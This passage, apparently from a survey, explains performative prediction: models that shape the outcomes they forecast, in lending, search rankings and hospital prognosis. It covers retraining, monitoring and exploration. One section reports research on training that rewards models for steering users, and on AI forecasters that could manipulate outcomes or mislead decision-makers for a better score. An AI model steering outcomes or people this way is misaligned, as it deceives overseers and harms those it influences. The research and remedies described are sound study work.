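The forecast of 1 does better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this effect from ordinary learning by comparing a new model θ with the current model φ:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on existing data, which learning reduces. The bracket is the change in error from changing the data, which is called steering. If the lender moves from 0.6 to 1, the error on existing data rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but steering reduces it by 0.20, so total error falls by 0.04. A lender looking only at the old data would have no reason to make the move, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

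"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. In this example the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as the forecast p rises. A forecast of 0 would produce the fewest defaults, 30 per cent, but the largest error, 0.30. A lender that chose the most accurate forecast would therefore choose the one that causes the most defaults.

The gap between stable and optimal models shrinks as the model's influence decreases. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L caps how fast the loss changes with the data. In the lending example this bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible forecasts, so it rules nothing out. If each extra point in the forecast raised the default rate by only 0.05 points, the bound would be 0.1.

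### Whether training would lead to steering

Ordinary supervised learning treats the data as fixed, so it does not reward a model for making later outcomes easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They tested whether changing the algorithm could reveal such an incentive, mainly by adding population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of models from the best fifth.

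In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. Training used only the immediate reward, so the program was not supposed to cooperate. Programs trained with a standard method passed the test. With population-based training and many models, programs often cooperated, because the algorithm copied programs with higher scores, and those that had happened to cooperate earlier scored higher.

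Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the program cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its previous move, so it often cooperated just as it received the reward for having cooperated before, and the algorithm credited that reward to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and that users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Because these influences were built in, the simulation is evidence about the effect of the training method, not about the size of such shifts on a real news site.

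Companies can create a similar selection process when they test several versions of a model on live users and keep the best performer. That version may steer users even if nobody at the company intended it to. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists such A/B tests among the ways to optimise a model's results after deployment, including its influence on users.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each model to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another model got the benefit of any change it made. This brought unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

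### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A forecaster that understands how its forecasts affect outcomes can deliberately steer those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider both human experts and "oracle" AI systems, which would answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast earns a higher expected score than any other when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. Squared error gives such a rule, but in the lending example it rewards a forecast of 1 when the true probability is 0.8.

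Changing the rule does not solve this in general. For every strictly proper rule, there is a response that has a single fixed point but gives another forecast a higher score. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never correct, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rules bring the best-paid forecast as close to correct as desired. But they make the stakes very uneven: an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random responses, the average distance between the best-paid forecast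 and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

Changing the training procedure works better. Training does not reward forecasts for steering the outcome if it holds the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then repeats with the new probabilities, as repeated retraining does. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse a version in which the training calculation ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

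Retraining makes the forecasts calibrated, but the starting forecast determines which fixed point they reach. In the newspaper example, retraining leads to a forecast of 10 per cent if it starts just below 60 per cent, and 90 per cent if it starts just above. Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between forecasters as another remedy. If two forecasters are rewarded only for the difference between their scores, neither gains from making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps both equally. The paper applies this to forecasts of what would happen under each of several possible decisions. Earlier work had shown that a single forecaster in this setting may have reason to mislead the decision-maker.

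Someone may still have to decide which correct forecast to publish. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) that fairness researchers have paid little attention to the ethics of such choices. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions. On the mitigation view, forecasters should model how people respond to a forecast and correct for it, which would still leave the newspaper with more than one correct figure. On the appraisal view, a forecast's influence can be good, so the newspaper could choose 10 per cent for the bank's sake. But readers who learned of this might stop trusting its forecasts, which would change how they respond.

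### Measuring a search engine's influence

How much a firm could gain from steering depends on how strongly people respond to it. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action f. The formula averages the change over all users for each available action, and P is the largest of these averages. Measuring the effect of one action therefore gives a lower limit on P. Hardt and colleagues prove that P limits how much a firm can gain from steering. In their economic model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes have none.

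In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such effects on Google and Bing. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search pages before they appeared. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, about 99 per cent of them on Google. When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the original first result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain, in the case that led it to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring Google's shopping service.

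Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so all of these rankings were close to performatively stable. An engineer who checked only whether the top result got the most clicks would conclude that any of them was correct. Relevance still affected clicks, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

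On pages with a shopping box, which made up 3.2 per cent of the recorded events, clicks on the first result fell by 66 per cent. This larger figure combines the effects of a lower rank, advertisements and boxes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it to estimate that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the traffic to a hypothetical shopping site. With the 44 per cent reduction from the swap alone, the same calculation gives about 20 per cent.

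Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants through personal contact or email, so other users may respond differently. They measured how rankings affect clicks but did not study whether Google later used those clicks to change its rankings, which would complete the feedback loop.

### Objections to the framework

Under the distribution map, a given model always produces the same data distribution, whichever models came before it. But people often take longer to respond to a new model. Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus a quarter of the current forecast and a quarter of the previous one. If the forecast rises from 0 to 10 and stays there, the outcome is 12.5 in the first round and 15 in the next. A developer who measured only the first round would miss half of the forecast's effect. The survey describes work by Brown and colleagues that lets the response depend on the past and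 proves that retraining still converges under a broader sensitivity condition.

The size of ε is also hard to verify. It has to cover every pair of possible models, but a developer sees data only from models already deployed. Those data can give a lower bound on ε but can't show that it is small enough. A developer can instead record each prediction and use it as an input when modelling the outcome. As with predicting default from the interest rate, this needs overlap. Suitable random variation in the predictions provides overlap, but a smooth, deterministic rule may not.

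A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so proofs that assume strong convexity do not apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. Two networks with different parameters but identical predictions then produce identical data. By measuring how sensitive the data are to changes in predictions, the paper proves convergence without requiring convexity in the parameters.

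Jumps in how people respond to predictions raise the same difficulty as in the 1954 argument. If a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, applicants slightly below have a strong reason to raise their scores, while those far below may not try. Standard models of perfectly rational applicants therefore predict sudden changes in behaviour when the threshold moves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a finding by Jagadeesan and colleagues that, in this setting, there may be no stable model if some applicants do not respond strategically. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead assume that people respond with some error, which smooths the jumps. This assumption is probably more realistic, since few applicants know exactly how a lender calculates their score.

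## Why accuracy after deployment can mislead: hospital models

Hospitals use outcome prediction models to estimate, for example, whether a patient will survive six months or deteriorate overnight. Doctors choose treatments with these estimates in mind, and the treatments affect the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check the model. A model can therefore predict well after deployment while making care worse, or predict badly because it has made care better.

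*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model can harm patients yet still appear accurate after deployment. The paper calls a model harmful if treatment based on it leads to worse outcomes for some group of patients than the old treatment rule did. It calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from the earlier sense of a self-fulfilling prediction, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients.

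### A harmful model with a rising AUC

The paper's main example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre wants to give it to fewer patients. It trains a model on its own records to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a high predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

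Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and used to treat them all. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive if treated and 20 per cent if not. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 per cent survive either way. The model correctly learns survival rates of 40 and 70 per cent from the old records, and the centre now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent. With two groups, AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the higher prediction and the share of deaths that come from the other group.

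| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors, slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% |
| Share of survivors with slow tumours | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| Share of deaths with fast tumours | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the model appears to work better than it did in development.

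Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as tumour speed, and that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. After deployment, doctors treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The proof also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that neither group's outcome is certain. If treatment does not lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, AUC cannot fall. If treatment lowers it in both groups, AUC must fall. This is because treatment goes to the group with the higher prediction, so a treatment that raises the probability widens the gap between the groups.

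Another proposition is that the model is harmful if the new rule takes treatment away from a group that the treatment was helping, or gives it to a group that it hurts. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so a high AUC in a validation study does not rule out harm.

Under these assumptions only one group's treatment changes. An evaluator who knows the earlier practice can therefore tell from the change in AUC whether that group did better or worse:

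| Who gets treatment under the model | Practice before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

Few hospitals fit these assumptions exactly, because doctors usually treated only some patients before they had a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to review models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper test.

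### A useful warning that looks inaccurate

Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would deteriorate under usual care. An early-warning model that tells the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.70. The hospital then sends doctors an alert for each high-risk patient, and the extra care reduces deteriorations in that group from 40 to 15. Total deteriorations fall from 50 to 25, but AUC falls to 0.56. If the extra care left only five deteriorations in the high-risk group, AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than guessing. A hospital that judged the system by its AUC might switch it off even though it was preventing deteriorations.

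A low AUC after deployment can still mean that a model predicts poorly. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that an outside evaluation at a large academic centre found an AUC of 0.63, with two thirds of sepsis patients missed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that results like this could reflect either poor predictions or successful prevention. Poor prediction seems the likelier explanation here, because prevention would have to be remarkably effective to produce this result. If the model had identified 80 of every 100 future cases, alerts would have had to prevent 70 of those 80 for the 20 missed cases to make up two thirds of the remaining 30.

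### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that 40 per cent of patients given a 40 per cent chance have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent now survive. The check would also flag the successful early-warning system, which predicts 40 per cent deterioration in a group where only 15 per cent deteriorate. The direction of the error suggests which model did harm, but sicker patients or a change in other treatments could produce the same gap.

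Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, deploying it has changed no group's outcome rate. The model must give the two groups different predictions, because otherwise the rule would treat them alike. Calibration then means that each group's prediction equals its actual outcome rate. Since each group's prediction is the same before and after deployment, its outcome rate must be the same too. Either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome.

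They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had stopped treating the slow tumours instead, survival in that group would have stayed at 70 per cent, both predictions would have remained correct, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. With more than two kinds of patient, gains and losses among people who share a score could also cancel out.

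Retraining can hide the harm. A new radiotherapy model trained on records made after the change would predict 20 per cent survival for fast tumours and 70 per cent for slow ones. The centre would continue to withhold treatment from the same patients, and both predictions would come true. The new model would therefore be performatively stable, but survival across both groups would remain at 45 per cent.

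### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

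Asthmatics with pneumonia really did have a below-average risk, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and treated them aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner. This explanation came from doctors on the project, and testing it by giving asthmatics less care would have been unethical.

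Test data could not reveal the danger, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care. If hospitals had used the model to send asthmatics home, more of them would have died, and monitoring would have exposed the mistake only after those deaths lowered the model's accuracy.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because they assumed it had also learned the asthma pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, where they could see the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using data on 14,199 patients from the project. It learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. They suspect these have the same cause.

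Caruana argues that deleting features such as asthma does not solve the problem. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, for example, which could carry some of the same information. He recommends keeping the feature and editing the model. But somebody still has to choose the new weight for asthma, and the records contain few asthmatics who received ordinary care. He also notes that the original prediction could be right for an insurer forecasting costs under existing care, even though it is wrong for deciding who needs that care.

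### Life support after cardiac arrest

A prognosis can have the same effect without any computer model. Many patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and most deaths among them follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family stop treatment because tests suggest severe brain damage. The decision may be reasonable, but it means nobody will find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

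Suppose a test predicts that 100 patients will never recover, and it is wrong about five of them. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, they all die and the test appears to have been right every time. A model trained on these records would learn that the test result means certain death, which could encourage doctors to withdraw support from later patients sooner.

Several studies have tried to estimate how many such mistakes occur. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts reviewed records from one American centre. Of 2,391 comatose patients, 1,431 had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The experts thought 913 of these (64 per cent) had some chance of recovery, meaning at least 1 per cent (HealthDay, *Study looks at recovery potential in comatose patients*, 2025). If each of them had exactly a 1 per cent chance,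 about nine would have recovered. The experts' estimates may also reflect outcomes they had seen under similar withdrawal practices.

Comparisons with patients who stayed on life support avoid relying on opinion. NEJM Journal Watch describes a registry study that matched 459 patients whose life support ended within three days of cardiac arrest with 1,162 patients whose life support did not end in that period. In the second group, 43 per cent survived with good neurological function. That figure would apply to the first group only if the matching accounted for everything the doctors saw at the bedside.

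The risk seems to depend on the strength of the evidence for a poor prognosis. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025), another matched study, found a negligible risk of self-fulfilling prophecy among patients who met at least two of the European guidelines' criteria for a poor outcome. Among those with an uncertain prognosis, withdrawal was associated with a lower chance of good recovery. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* also reports reassuring evidence from a hospital that usually waited at least seven days. Some of its patients stayed on life support despite poor test results, and none made an unexpected late recovery.

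Researchers can reduce the problem by delaying the decision to withdraw treatment or by studying places where doctors continue it. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a clinical trial protocol, generally bars doctors from withdrawing treatment because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied prognosis in patients whose treatment continued. Both approaches show how more patients fare when treatment continues, but they prolong treatment for some people who will not recover.

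### Retraining on changed outcomes

Hospitals often update their models because medical practice and patients change, but the new records may include outcomes that the old model altered.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a bad case of a feedback loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, with a death rate of about 10 per cent. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicted death, a doctor who trusted it would switch the patient to palliative care and the patient would die. Each such false alarm would then enter the training data as a correct prediction.

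When users trusted the model completely, the false-positive rate started at 20 per cent and kept rising as the researchers updated the model. For a logistic regression model, AUC stayed about the same because the ranking of patients hardly changed, but more and more patients scored above the alarm cutoff. In another test, retraining the model every year worked much better than leaving it unchanged when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

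Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst-case analysis. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions. A real doctor might also notice that a patient marked for palliative care was recovering.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. When a correct warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by survival. A model retrained on enough such records will underestimate the danger. In one simulation, correct warnings prevented 5 per cent of the deaths they predicted, yet a single retraining reduced AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90 per cent of deaths, the share of survivors correctly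 rated as safe fell from 44 to 27 per cent.

That loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. The simulation also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients the model had correctly rated as safe died of neglect. With 1,000 patients and a death rate of 10 per cent, the warnings would prevent four or five deaths, while neglect would cause about four. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also damaged models when there was little or no neglect, but these figures include its effect.

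They also found that one model can affect another. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney failure also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the data for a later mortality model. When the kidney model prevented half of the cases it correctly predicted, the mortality model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors it correctly rated as safe fell from 63 to 54 per cent.

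In October 2020, St Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on medical wards. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers then simulated retraining with a range of values informed by these observations. In the simulation closest to CHARTwatch's actual performance, about 10 per cent of correct alerts prevented the outcome. They estimated that each retraining would change AUC by less than 2 per cent, but that the changes would add up.

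The estimated loss of accuracy is much smaller than in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, even though alerts prevented twice the share of outcomes. The simulated neglect and differences between the patients may explain some of this. The Toronto figures are probably a better guide to an ordinary ward system, but they come from one hospital, and the loss of accuracy is still simulated. The studies also differ over the long run. Vaid and colleagues found that performance stabilised after two or three rounds of retraining, whereas a steady loss of 0.01 per round would lower an AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 in five rounds.

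Replacing a model can be more dangerous than a small fall in AUC suggests. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* shows that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration. In the early-warning example, a retrained model would predict a 15 per cent chance of deterioration for the high-risk group. If doctors then stopped giving those patients extra care, the rate would return to 40 per cent. The next model would predict that higher rate, and the predictions could alternate like the travel-time forecasts in the previous section.

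### Removing affected cases

A hospital can leave patients out of the training data if the model may have changed their outcomes. Colacci and colleagues tried removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and suggest that this may help. The method takes little effort, but it removes false alarms as well as patients whom the alert saved. Suppose 30 of 100 alerted patients would have deteriorated under usual care, and the alerts prevent three of these deteriorations. The recorded risk is then 27 per cent, close to the true risk of 30 per cent. Removing the 73 patients who did not deteriorate leaves only patients who did, so the risk among alerted patients appears to be 100 per cent. A model trained on these data may still rank patients well, but its probabilities could be badly wrong.

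Adam and colleagues had more success in their simulation when they dropped every flagged patient, which avoids selecting patients by outcome. This worked almost as well as removing only the records known to be wrong, but it leaves no new information about the patients with the highest predicted risk. Dropping flagged patients also improved AUC when there was no feedback, so part of the benefit may be specific to their dataset.

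Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients from the data if doctors had acted on a prediction about them, and separately tried adding a feature that recorded such actions. Neither fully restored performance. They urge hospitals to log when and how doctors use predictions. Such a log would at least let analysts identify the affected patients, which may be impossible years later without one.

### Monitoring that accounts for treatment

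Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that monitoring guidance from American and European regulators mostly concerns predictive performance. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues show how to adjust such monitoring for treatment in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2024). Their example is a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to the prediction by scheduling a follow-up appointment.

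Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital without a follow-up appointment. Half are frail and have a 50 per cent risk of returning, and the others have a 30 per cent risk, so 40 would return if nobody had an appointment. Doctors arrange appointments for 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the others. About 17 of the 50 patients without an appointment return, so the model's warnings seem right only 34 per cent of the time. Reweighting by propensity, as in the earlier loan example, recovers the 40 per cent figure if the patients' records include the reasons for the doctors' choices.

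The weights also require overlap, which a good model can reduce. As doctors come to trust the model, they treat high-risk patients more consistently, until hardly any remain untreated. Feng and colleagues therefore consider a method without weights. The model predicts each patient's risk with and without an appointment, and the hospital checks only the prediction that matches what the doctor did. It adds up the errors beyond a set tolerance and raises an alarm if the total over any recent run of patients becomes too large. In their simulations, this usually detected a deteriorating model faster than the weighted methods. However, the method is slow to detect errors about treatments that doctors rarely choose, and its result is harder to interpret than a familiar accuracy figure.

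In the same simulations, monitoring without any adjustment detected changes fastest when the risk changed for everybody, but was among the slowest in some other cases. An earlier paper by Feng and others, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), shows that some hidden selection is tolerable if the bias it causes stays constant over time, and that trusting a model too much may delay the discovery that its performance has declined.

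A hospital can use these methods to check whether the model's predictions are still accurate, but not whether showing those predictions to doctors helps patients.

### Withheld alerts and randomised deployment

A hospital can obtain outcomes unaffected by the model's alerts by calculating every patient's risk but hiding a random share of the alerts. Outcomes for the patients whose alerts are hidden show how accurate the model is under usual care, and their records are suitable for retraining. Comparing these patients with those whose alerts are shown reveals whether the alerts help.

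Hiding alerts can harm patients who might have benefited from them. If every 100 alerts prevent three deteriorations, hiding 100 of 1,000 alerts would allow an expected three more. The hospital would also learn relatively little from 100 patients. If 30 of them deteriorated, the estimated rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note that using only a trial's control group gives an unbiased evaluation but wastes the data on treated patients, so they develop a way to use both groups.

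Adam and colleagues object that random variation in a model's decisions could make clinicians distrust it, because similar patients might get different predictions. When alerts are hidden, doctors who are used to the system may take the absence of an alert as reassurance and watch the patient less closely than they did before the system existed. Doctors may also apply what they learn from the alerts they see to other patients, which would make the alerts look less useful than they are.

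Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which the hospital gives some caregivers access to the model, withholds it from others, and compares average patient outcomes between the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, 45 per cent of patients whose doctors had the model would survive, compared with 55 per cent of the other doctors' patients, and the higher AUC would not matter.

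Such trials need about 390 patients in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 55 per cent, and roughly four times as many to detect half that difference. These figures assume that each patient is assigned separately. Assigning whole practices or wards requires more patients, because patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes.

A hospital may also update the model before the trial ends. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from an earlier trial can bound or estimate the effect of a model that the trial did not test. This is easiest when the update is small. If it changes the advice for only 2 per cent of patients, and doctors treat everyone else as before, overall survival cannot change by more than two percentage points.

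## Exploration: collecting outcomes the model would not choose to see

Exploration means deliberately taking some actions the model does not recommend in order to learn their outcomes. For example, a hospital that hides a random share of its alerts accepts some harm now to learn how patients fare without them. A lender makes a similar trade if it approves a few applicants, chosen by lottery from those its model would decline.

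A greedy system always takes the action with the best predicted outcome, which can make an error in its predictions permanent. Suppose a lender earns $200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $1,000 on each default, so it breaks even if one borrower in six defaults. It makes ten trial loans to a new kind of applicant, whose true default rate is 10 per cent. The chance that at least two of the ten default is 26 per cent. If that happens, the lender records a default rate of 20 per cent or more and stops lending to such applicants, so it sees no later outcomes that could correct the estimate. But if a group with a high default rate happens to start well, the lender keeps lending to it and soon sees the defaults. Lasting errors in a greedy system are therefore mostly too pessimistic.

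Random exploration also prevents selection for reasons missing from the data. If a lottery decides which declined applicants get loans, nothing a loan officer noticed in an interview can affect the choice among them.

### Three rules for exploring

Suppose a video site must choose between two clips for a viewer. Its model estimates a 10 per cent chance that the viewer will finish clip A and an 8 per cent chance for clip B. The site has shown A often, so the estimate for A has a standard error of only 1 percentage point. B is new, so its standard error is 3 points. A greedy site would always show A, although B could easily be the better clip.

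Under the simplest remedy, ε-greedy, the site picks one of K clips uniformly at random with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise shows the clip the model ranks highest. The top-ranked clip then has a propensity of 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other clip has a propensity of ε/K.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and picks the option with the highest total. With a bonus of 1.96 standard errors, A scores 12.0 and B scores 13.9, so the site shows B. As more people see B, its standard error and bonus shrink, so the site keeps showing it only if enough viewers finish it.

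Thompson sampling uses a probability distribution for each clip's true completion rate, based on the data so far. The site draws one number at random from each distribution and shows the clip with the higher draw. If both distributions are normal, the site shows B 26 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Chance of showing A | Chance of showing B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed random share, ε = 10% | 95% | 5% |
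| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 26% |

These chances are the propensities an analyst will need later. A fixed random share gives every clip a known propensity of at least ε/K, but it keeps showing clips already known to be poor. Thompson sampling wastes fewer views because a clip's chance of being shown falls as evidence against it builds up. Its propensities change with every model update, so the site should calculate and store them when it makes each choice.

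Under a UCB rule, earlier outcomes determine which clip the site shows each time, so every propensity is 0 or 1. The rule can be good at finding the better clip and still leave a log without overlap, even if the log eventually contains many views of both clips.

### The price of 800 random loans

Suppose the lender declines 40,000 applicants a year and approves 2 per cent of them at random. If the true default rate among declined applicants is 20 per cent, about 160 of the 800 loans will default. The lender loses $160,000 on those and earns $128,000 on the other 640, a net loss of $32,000. In return, it can estimate that rate to within about 2.8 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Halving that margin would take four times as many loans, which would lead to about four times as many defaults.

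The experiment pays for itself if it shows that the cutoff is in the wrong place. For example, if the 10,000 declined applicants closest to the cutoff would default at only 12 per cent, approving all of them would earn the lender $560,000 a year. If there is no such group, the lender has spent $32,000 and confirmed that its cutoff was about right.

The lottery can give applicants different chances of approval. If everyone has a 2 per cent chance, only 200 of the loans go to the group near the cutoff, and the margin of error for that group is 4.5 points. The lender could instead approve 5 per cent of that group and 1 per cent of the remaining 30,000. It would still make 800 loans, but with about 128 defaults, and the margin for the group near the cutoff would fall to 2.8 points. The margin for all declined applicants would widen to 3.6 points. The lender would also have to weight the results,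 counting each loan near the cutoff 20 times and each of the others 100 times.

Real exploration can cost far more. Of the loans that Monedo approved at random in Spain, 66 per cent went bad. At that rate, 528 of 800 loans would go bad.

### Why the best threshold starts lenient

A lender can also explore without a lottery, by setting a lower standard for kinds of applicant it knows little about. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for applicants who all look alike and share an unknown chance p of repaying. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c, and a declined application earns nothing, so lending is worthwhile if p is above c. The lender's evidence consists of n outcomes, of which a share p̂ were repayments. Each later loan counts for slightly less than the one before, by a discount factor γ. The value of the lender's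 position is then

V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[p̂ · V(n + 1, p̂₊) + (1 − p̂) · V(n + 1, p̂₋)], 0 },

where p̂₊ and p̂₋ are the repayment rates on record after one more repayment or one more default. The term p̂ − c is the expected profit on the next loan. The bracket is the value of what follows, including the chance to use what the lender has learned. The 0 is the value of stopping.

In the running example, the lender needs 83.3 per cent of borrowers to repay. Suppose its evidence amounts to five loans, four of them repaid. The next loan has an expected loss of $40. But there is a two-thirds chance that the next two borrowers both repay, which would raise the estimated repayment rate to six in seven and the expected profit to about $29 a loan. If γ is 0.99, making those two loans and continuing only if both borrowers repay is worth about $1,800. The lender should therefore approve the next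 applicant despite the expected loss.

With 400 repayments in 500 loans, the estimate is again 80 per cent, but further outcomes will hardly change it. Even learning the true rate for certain would be worth less than the $40 the lender expects to lose on the next loan, so the lender should stop. Wei proves that, in general, the lowest acceptable repayment rate starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes arrive.

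Under this policy, a lender that stops approving applicants gets no more outcomes, so it never starts again. The best policy can therefore end in a permanent mistake, because past some point checking is expected to cost more than its discounted benefit. Wei shows that a lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of approving. Whether exploration should ever end depends on how much weight the lender gives to applicants far in the future.

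*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the policy to applicants with different features. With only a few types of applicant, each type gets its own threshold. With many features, a model estimates each applicant's chance of success, and refitting it on resampled data shows how certain that estimate is. In tests on lending and criminal-justice data, the policy generally did better than standard supervised learning and bandit methods, a family that includes the three rules above. Like UCB, the policy decides without randomness, so its log would not suit later reweighting.

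### Random and targeted tax audits

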